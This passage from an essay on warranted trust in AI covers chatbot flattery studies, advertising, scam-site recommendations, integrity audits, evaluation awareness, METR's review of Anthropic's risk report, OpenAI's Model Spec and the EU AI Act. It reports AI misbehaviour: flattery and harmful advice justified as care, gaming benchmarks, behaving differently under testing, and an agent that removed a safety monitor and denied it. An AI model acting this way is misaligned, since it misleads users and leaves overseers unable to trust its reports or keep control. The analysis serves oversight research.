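One weakness is that the other chatbot was no more honest, since it was instructed to condemn the participant whatever the facts. People have good reason to distrust such an adviser, so some of the gap may come from distrust of unfair criticism. This objection is weaker for a companion experiment in which 804 people imagined themselves in quarrels from the forum. The critical reply in that experiment agreed with the forum's verdict, and the flattering reply still raised both kinds of trust by about 6%.

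Distrust also gave people little protection. Another 801 participants read replies that they believed came from a person or an AI. They trusted the AI less, but its flattery affected their view of the quarrel as much as a person's did.

Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, so a developer who trains on such ratings may see trust go up as the model becomes more flattering.

### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

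A chatbot's operator may also want to increase sales. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August the advertisements were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so this was at most about a dollar per user per year. OpenAI says the advertisements support the free version of ChatGPT.

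OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, reports that the ad business covers 89 countries and has more than 100,000 advertisers, up from the 20,000 that The Information reports for late August.

Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a custom language model that works out what a user wants over several turns of conversation, runs auctions and serves the sponsored placements. Schoon (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that OpenAI is also testing advertisements that appear while users wait for a reply. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announces more tools for businesses to measure what their advertisements achieve.

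Selling advertisements is not exploitation, and none of these announcements shows that payments change ChatGPT's answers. Users can also discount a placement they recognise as sponsored, which they cannot do with a commission hidden in a ranking. But two conditions for exploitation are met, because there is a measure of commercial success and the model can infer users' needs from what they write. A person who has spent an evening telling a chatbot about their debts has revealed much more than someone who types "loan" into a search engine. Whether that person is offered debt advice or an expensive loan depends on what the operator allows and what the system optimises for.

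Users may also find it harder to tell an adviser from a seller. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September, describes a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which a user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. The user then moves from an assistant to a seller's representative without leaving the chatbot, and may extend to the representative the trust that the assistant earned.

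### When scammers fool a chatbot

A chatbot can send its users to a dishonest shop even if nobody has paid its operator. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a November 2026 study by the company Podqi. Podqi asked three chatbots questions about roughly 151 brands, such as where to buy them and which regional websites they had. Risky sites that impersonated real retailers, posed as defunct ones or sold knock-offs appeared in 15% of answers from Perplexity, 8% from ChatGPT and 4% from Gemini.

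Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% listed it without comment, and only 9% warned the user against it. Results were worst for smaller brands.

Users whom a chatbot sends to a fake shop may lose more money than a buyer whose assistant favours a paying seller, but the chatbot's failure is one of reliability. It recommends the site because it has mistaken it for a real shop, and the scammers profit rather than the chatbot's operator. A chatbot that was better at recognising fake shops would stop recommending them, but greater skill would not stop an assistant from favouring sellers that pay commission. The failure would be one of integrity if an operator earned money from the fake shops and neglected to remove them for that reason, but Landymore does not report this.

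Scammers cause these errors deliberately, however, so a past error rate is a poor guide to the future. Once they find a trick that works on a chatbot, they can repeat it, and the error rate can rise even though the chatbot has not changed. Finding such a trick seems to take little effort. Landymore mentions a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other people that he was a champion hot-dog eater.

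Buyers can at least protect themselves by looking up a shop's address independently before they enter card details.

### Whether companies lose by exploiting users

Exploiting users may be bad for business, since customers who feel cheated leave and warn others. There is some evidence for this. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a public backlash against its flattery. De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to imagine a companion app that answered their goodbye in one of several ways. On a scale from 0 to 100, their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply and 74 after one in which the companion grabbed them by the arm.

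Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, point out that users who distrust a platform may stay but change how they behave, which spoils the data the platform learns from. In their mathematical model, the platform commits to an algorithm, and the user, who knows the algorithm, then decides how to respond to its recommendations. A naive user clicks on whatever they like, while a strategic user considers how each click will affect later recommendations.

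One of their examples, with figures added here, concerns films. A user enjoys eight in ten horror films and two in ten comedies, but the platform classifies people only as horror fans, comedy fans or people who like everything. If the user clicks on every film they enjoy, the platform classifies them as liking everything and recommends both kinds equally, so they enjoy only half of what they see. If they ignore all comedies, it classifies them as a horror fan and recommends only horror, so they enjoy eight in ten.

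At first the platform also benefits from the extra clicks. But its records now wrongly indicate that this user never watches comedies. If it considers recommending less horror, it will predict that the user would click on nothing, when they would click on one comedy in five. Cen and colleagues prove that such predictions can be badly wrong even when the platform changes its algorithm only slightly.

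They call a platform trustworthy if it meets two conditions. Writing U for the user's long-run benefit, these are

U(naive) ≥ U(strategic) and U(naive) ≥ κ,

where κ (kappa) is some minimum benefit. The user must have nothing to gain from strategic behaviour and must also do reasonably well. The second condition is necessary because a platform that recommended only videos everyone hates would meet the first, since no strategy would help. A platform that meets both gets honest data and keeps its users, so trustworthiness can be in its own interest.

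Cen and colleagues accept that a platform has less reason to be trustworthy if it gains a great deal from strategic behaviour, makes little use of data for prediction or runs little risk of losing users. Their assumption that users know the algorithm matters even more. They expect imperfect knowledge to make the platform's problems worse, which is plausible if users suspect tricks that are not there. But in this model, being untrustworthy costs a platform money only if its users distrust it. A buyer who has never heard of a commission has nothing to adapt to and will go on answering the assistant's questions truthfully, so the company collects both the commission and good data.

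A company's incentive to exploit its users depends largely on what they notice and whether they can leave. Suppose it can make an extra $30 from a user by exploiting them, but loses $200 in future profit if the user leaves.

| Situation | Users who notice | Of those, users who leave | Average loss per exploited user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice and easy to leave | 50% | 80% | $80 |
| Hard to notice | 5% | 80% | $8 |
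| Hard to leave | 50% | 10% | $10 |

Exploitation loses money in the first situation and makes money in the other two.

Users may not leave a product even when they have some sense that it is manipulating them. In De Freitas and colleagues' survey, people rated the "before you go" hook, the tactic that had kept people longest, as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Yet their intention to quit was 43, no higher than for the neutral reply. If actual customers behave the same way, companies will lose customers over crude manipulation but not over the more effective kind. They may even gain from flattery, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that misled them. However, both studies measured intentions after a brief encounter, and people might lose patience with a flattering chatbot over several months.

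Other users notice but have no good alternative. A patient whose insurer offers only one triage chatbot has to use it or do without. Someone who has confided in a companion app for a year would have to start again with a new one, which may be no better.

Market pressure is weakest when few users are harmed. A company that exploits only 2% of its users can directly lose at most that 2%. The other 98% have had good service and will say so in reviews that new customers will read. The backlash against GPT-4o's flattery came when many people could see the same fault, but with a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, only people inclined to approve of the fault would see it.

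Cen and colleagues suggest that platforms should let users choose between algorithms and make it easy to give feedback. Feedback can help if staff read it to find out which users the system is failing. But if the company trains the system to maximise positive feedback, as Williams and colleagues did, feedback becomes another way to exploit users. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will curb flattery and call for audits before release. The European Union's AI Act already bans some forms of manipulation.

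## What can justify each kind of trust

Market pressure does not reliably stop companies from exploiting users, so users need other grounds for trusting a system. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) distinguish good grounds from bad ones. They call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that in principle a change in that trustworthiness would change how much people trust the system.

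Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a system because of its polished interface. A developer with a large budget can afford both a good interface and an accurate model, so the two often go together. But this user would trust the system just as much if someone made the model worse, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model is accurate and always works as the user expects.

Jacovi and colleagues suggest that researchers measure people's trust in a system, make the system better or worse, and then measure their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

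Suppose buyers rate an honest shopping assistant at 5.8 out of 7. Its operator switches to a much less accurate model, buyers notice wrong specifications, and the rating falls to 4.1. The operator then restores the old model but adds commissions to the ranking formula. The rating returns to 5.8 because buyers cannot see the commissions. Their trust in the assistant's reliability was at least partly warranted, but their trust in its integrity was not, even while it was honest.

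Users often discover errors themselves, but they seldom discover a hidden commission unless someone has arranged for them to find out. An auditor could alert them by publicly withdrawing a seal of approval, and buyers who trusted the seal would then stop trusting the assistant.

Jacovi and colleagues also insist on stating what people trust a system to do, which they call a contract. A shopping assistant can keep a contract to describe products accurately while breaking one to put the buyer first. Stating the contract also helps with reliability, because a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time can still be useful to a loan officer who knows which applicants it usually gets right.

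### Reasoning and behaviour as grounds for trust

Warranted trust can rest on how a system reasons. Jacovi and colleagues call this intrinsic trust. The user has to understand the system's actual reasoning, and that reasoning has to match how the user thinks such a question should be decided. Jacovi and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. The patient doesn't need to understand the studies, only that they are respectable and support the doctor's claims.

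People often cannot judge a system's reliability by following its steps. A patient may understand every step of a small decision tree without knowing whether it is good medicine. Integrity can be easier to judge this way, because a patient needs no medical training to object to a formula that secretly includes the insurer's costs. But this works only if the explanation is true. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user approval almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

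Trust can also rest on a system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues call this extrinsic trust and describe it as "trust in the evaluation scheme". A system can pass a good evaluation only if it can keep the contract. Evidence of this kind comes from test sets, records of use and experts who vouch for the system.

### Evidence of reliability

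A test set is a set of cases with known answers. Its designer can choose the cases to suit a particular contract, for instance to compare how a model performs for people of different races. Jacovi and colleagues point out that the test is valid only if the cases resemble those in later use, conditions do not change much and the score measures what is promised in the contract.

A system that tested well can become less reliable when conditions change, even if the system itself stays the same. Suppose the invoice system misreads 2% of printed invoices and 30% of handwritten ones. If 5% of the test invoices are handwritten, its overall error rate is 3.4%, below the 10% at which checking invoices for office supplies becomes worthwhile. The firm then takes on suppliers who write by hand, and the handwritten share rises to 40%, which raises the error rate to 13.2%. If the developer published separate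 error rates for printed and handwritten invoices, the firm could work this out in advance.

Records of use avoid this problem at first because the cases are real. But the firm cannot choose the cases, and often nobody knows the right answers. For example, a buyer who keeps a pair of headphones may be happy with them or may just have missed the return deadline.

Such records also contain few rare events, and the rule of three gives the number of trials needed to rule out a low error rate. Engineers can sometimes get around this by causing the rare event deliberately, but only if somebody has thought of it. If someone had unplugged the antenna cable on the *Royal Majesty* in harbour, the crew would have learned more about that danger in an hour than from three and a half years of accurate positions.

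Most people rely on certificates because they cannot run such tests. They then have to judge whether the certifier is competent and honest, instead of whether the system is reliable. As Jacovi and colleagues note, this is trust between people, and the certifier may not be vulnerable to the system's decisions as the user is. A certificate also covers only the version that the certifier examined. The developer of an AI system may replace its model several times a year, so a certificate is of little use without a rule about which changes require a new examination.

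### Evidence of integrity

All of this evidence can come from situations in which nobody gains by acting against the user. A test of integrity has to set the user's interests against someone else's, because honest and dishonest systems behave differently only when those interests conflict.

The test cases also have to include conflicts close enough for the incentive to change the system's choice. For example, suppose an assistant gives the buyer's interests a weight of 0.6, and one seller pays a commission of $15. By the earlier formula, the assistant recommends that seller's product only if the best product is worth less than $10 more. An auditor who tests only pairs of products that differ in value by $20 will see perfect recommendations and may conclude that commissions have no influence.

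A better method is to vary the gap and find the point at which the recommendation switches. If c is the commission and d is the gap at that point, the weight on the buyer's interests is

w = c / (c + d).

Here w is 15 / (15 + 10), or 0.6. An assistant that ignores commissions switches at a gap of zero, so its w is 1. An auditor who can set the commissions in a test version can therefore measure how much they affect its recommendations, but an outsider who sees only the recommendations usually can't.

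Manzini and colleagues point out that developers know much more than users about a system's goals and the checks it has undergone. Disclosing who pays the operator and what the system optimises for gives users a reason to look for a conflict of interest, but users cannot tell from a notice that the operator "may earn a commission" whether w is 0.99 or 0.4.

People also find it hard to correct for a conflict of interest they know about. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure therefore works best when it helps an auditor or a competitor, who can act on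 it more effectively than a single buyer.

A system must also behave the same way when nobody is checking. Manzini and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case in which a company appears to have betrayed its customers' trust. The cars' software recognised laboratory tests and switched on the full emission controls only during them. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would have confirmed the false result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads.

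AI models can also recognise that they are being tested without anyone having programmed them to, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In March 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's tests of the model's alignment were, because evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

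Training can also undermine a test that a model does not recognise. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

An auditor of a shopping assistant could use secret test accounts or, with users' permission, examine a random sample of real recommendations. Test accounts may look artificial, and a random sample can miss the few users whom the system exploits. The auditor should therefore sample more heavily from users who seem anxious, lonely or short of money.

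Finally, penalties can give a company a reason to behave well whatever its motives, as long as the expected penalty exceeds the gain. With a $15 commission and one chance in 1,000 of detection, the penalty must be more than $15,000 per recommendation. If secret audits raise the chance of detection to 1%, a penalty of just over $1,500 is enough. More auditing is often the better option, because a company cannot pay a fine larger than its assets.

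A user who relies on penalties to make a company behave well does not need to know the company's motives. Manzini and colleagues note that some philosophers distinguish trust from confidence, which rests on outside rules and mechanisms. A hospital patient may know nothing about the surgeon's character but have confidence in medical licensing and the courts. Such confidence depends on how well the rules are enforced, so the employer who treats women well for fear of the law would have less reason to do so if enforcement were weak. Penalties also cannot deter a model that has learned to flatter its users, although they can make its developer look for the problem.

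### Design, organisation and outside governance

Manzini and colleagues propose gathering evidence at three levels: the design of the assistant, the practices of the organisation that develops it, and governance by third parties. They want each level to cover both competence and alignment, and argue that users need all three because each has gaps. The evidence for the shopping assistant might look like this.

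| Level | Evidence of reliability | Evidence of integrity | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Error rates for each type of product | Recommendations that do not change with the commission | Behaviour that appears only in wide use |
| Organisation | A record of finding and correcting errors after release | A statement of who pays and what the ranking optimises | Whatever the company gains by hiding |
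| Outside governance | Certification against a shared standard | Secret audits, penalties and compensation | Information the company withholds |

At the design level, developers need to test the assistant throughout its development and study how people interact with it. They may find that a humanlike manner is sometimes helpful. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a friendly AI tutor that encourages pupils to work on their calculus without misleading them about its competence or its alignment with their interests. Developers can also make the assistant pause periodically so that the user can review what it is doing, which makes some harmful actions easier to catch.

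Good design is not enough to justify trust, partly because large models can show abilities and behaviour that their developers did not predict. People also use assistants in conditions that nobody tested. Manzini and colleagues describe assistants that have to agree on a restaurant for several users, where one user may gain from having an uncooperative assistant although everyone would be better off if all the assistants cooperated. Users also need to know what the company does with the sensitive details that assistants learn about them, and testing an assistant's answers will not reveal this.

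At the organisational level, a company can make what Manzini and colleagues call verifiable claims, which are precise enough for someone to prove false. An auditor could refute the claim "Commissions never affect the order of recommendations" by finding one recommendation that changed with a commission, whereas "We put our customers first" is too vague to refute. Companies can also set up a testing team independent of the people who build the product, and publish their procedures for monitoring it after release.

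These practices depend on a company that may have reasons to conceal what it finds. It may also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as withholding details that would help someone misuse the system. Manzini and colleagues cite the observation that a company can improve its reputation as soon as it commits to principles, and that breaking them often has few concrete consequences.

Outside bodies can check a company's claims, hold it to account and give users a way to seek compensation. But when a shop's AI assistant runs on another company's model, each company can blame the other for a biased recommendation. Manzini and colleagues accept that evidence from all three levels can indicate, but not fully prove, that an assistant is trustworthy.

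### OpenAI's Model Spec as a stated standard

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, "our public description of how we want our models to behave". *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) reorganises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. At least three of them bear directly on integrity. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes doing work that people can rely on, so it also covers reliability.

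In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the Spec states a contract. It makes OpenAI's intentions easier to check, because outsiders can test models against a published rule and point out any departure. For example, the Spec directs models not to tell people what they want to hear. A tester could give a model the same business plan twice, once as a proud founder and once as a sceptical investor, and see whether its assessment changes.

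The Spec does not prove that the models follow it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Both statements are better evidence of the company's candour than the Spec is, because a company that wanted only to look good would have had more reason to withhold them.

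To be a useful test of integrity, a stated standard must also settle hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the old one, which he thought solid. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so do not show a model how to make difficult decisions. Conflicts of interest often require such decisions. Newsroom America describes a chain of command in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model subject to both. A buyer who uses a shop's assistant therefore needs to know how far the shop may steer the underlying model, as well as that the model is faithful to human intent.

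A company's sacrifices can be more informative than its written statements. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI policy campaigner, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin criticized Anthropic for, among other things, dropping its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended this change as necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as supporting California's AI safety law and filtering requests about biology very strictly.

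Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a great deal by taking these steps, but thinks that other considerations forced it to take several of them. That matters because a sacrifice is evidence of good motives only if a company with worse motives would have been less likely to make it. The abandoned commitment also shows users that a promise a company can withdraw on its own gives little assurance about what the company will do when keeping it requires a large sacrifice.

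### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A model is misaligned in this sense if it pursues aims that its developers and users would reject. In October, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

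Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

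A system's limited capability is a good reason to expect that it will not cause a catastrophe for now, but it is not evidence of integrity. Similarly, a cashier who has no key to the safe will not rob it, but that does not show that the cashier can be trusted with the key.

Invented figures can illustrate the point. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is well aligned, and the model then completes a year without causing serious harm. If it was incapable of causing such harm, the year would have looked the same whether or not it was well aligned, so the probability should stay at 50%. If it was capable, and a misaligned model would have had an 80% chance of causing visible harm, the probability that it is well aligned should rise to about 83%. Even this increase assumes that a capable, misaligned model would not wait until nobody was watching.

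A model's limited capability is also reassuring only while it lasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. As models improve, the case for their safety must rest more on safeguards and on evidence of alignment, which is where Jurkovic and colleagues found Anthropic's case weakest.

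Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither, and they changed no conclusions in response to its comments. Publishing such criticism makes it less likely that the reviewers were merely protecting the company, but a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is not fully independent.

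METR had more access for its November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on METR's word, which is much better than not knowing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

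Cotra sees a more basic obstacle in the lack of settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also do not make standardised claims about this that anyone could cleanly verify. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on what the figures mean, and researchers have to develop methods for measuring this risk before outside review of AI systems can work the same way.

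### The European Union's AI Act

The law also treats reliability and integrity differently. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, deals with reliability mainly through requirements for high-risk systems and with exploitation through bans.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which measures of accuracy they used. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must guard against biased outputs that influence later ones. The article sets no numerical threshold, since an error rate that is acceptable for sorting job applications may be unacceptable for a medical device.

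The high-risk category covers listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, as well as AI in certain regulated products. The insurer's chatbot would probably be in this category, but a shopping assistant usually would not.

Article 5 bans AI systems that manipulate people if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
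- Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The same article bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Here too, the objective or effect must be to distort behaviour materially, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. This ban does not require deception, so a system that truthfully offers ruinous loans to people in desperate poverty could break it.

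Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on penalties since 2 August 2025. A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the high-risk requirements, the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

The original timetable applied Article 15 to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so the original dates may no longer apply.

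A regulator does not have to prove that a company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, because an effect is enough to meet this condition. This matters for systems that learn to exploit users from their approval or the time they spend, although the word "purposefully" leaves room for dispute about manipulative techniques that nobody intended. But the other conditions exclude much of what integrity requires.

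| System | Article 15 | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant that favours paying sellers | Ordinarily does not apply | Probably allows it, as each buyer loses only a few dollars |
| Triage chatbot that secretly weighs the insurer's costs | Probably applies, but accurate estimates of risk may satisfy it | May ban it, if patients suffer significant harm because it deceives them |
| Companion chatbot that prolongs lonely users' conversations | Ordinarily does not apply | May ban it in severe cases, but loneliness is not a listed vulnerability |

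The triage chatbot's provider could truthfully state in the instructions that the chatbot estimates risk accurately, because the harm to patients comes from the threshold at which it sends them to hospital.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. Since 2022, European consumer law has required traders who provide search results to disclose clearly when someone has paid for a higher ranking. A hidden commission would seem to break that rule if a chatbot's recommendations count as search results.

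### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want to go further and require companies to put their users' interests first. Lawyers, doctors and trustees already have such duties. Jack Balkin (2016), in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, argued that online companies that collect sensitive data and invite people's trust should have similar but more limited duties. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog (2021), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, proposed requiring companies to act in the best interests of people who expose their data and online experiences to them. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, applied the idea to AI systems that advise people and called for designs that minimise conflicts of interest and disclose those that remain.

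A duty of loyalty could cover the small losses that Article 5 leaves out, because a disloyal adviser breaches it even without causing significant harm. How much it covers depends on the wording. The Data Care Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2018, would have barred online services from using people's data to benefit themselves at a user's expense. The ban would have applied only if this caused foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or was unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. A shop could argue that a commission costing each buyer $1.67 met neither condition.

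In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen object that company directors already have duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. They also doubt that a company can be loyal to its users while it earns most of its money by selling access to their attention, and they worry that a vague duty would distract lawmakers from changing the business model or the structure of the market. Balkin replied that a statute can give duties to users priority, which answers the objection about shareholders but not the one about advertising. A strict duty might require a shopping assistant to charge users instead of sellers, and some people could then no longer afford it.

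It is also difficult to decide what loyalty requires. A court can easily see that a hidden commission conflicts with a buyer's interests, but it would find it harder to decide whether a companion chatbot serves a lonely adult by talking for another hour at the adult's request. If companies have to act on their own view of a user's best interests, the duty could lead them to override what the user wants.

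Loyalty to the user can also harm other people. An assistant that posts false complaints about a hotel to get its user a refund is being loyal, so a duty of loyalty would need limits like those on lawyers, who may argue a client's case but may not forge evidence for it.

Enforcement is a problem too, since users cannot sue over a commission they never discover. The law of trusts offers part of a solution. A trustee who makes an unauthorised profit from the position generally has to hand it over, even if the beneficiary lost nothing. Under this rule, buyers using a shopping assistant would not have to prove a loss of $1.67 each. But a company that earned $1 million from hidden commissions and had a 10% chance of being caught would still expect to keep $900,000. Unless secret audits make detection nearly certain, deterring the company would require making it pay back considerably more than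 it gained.
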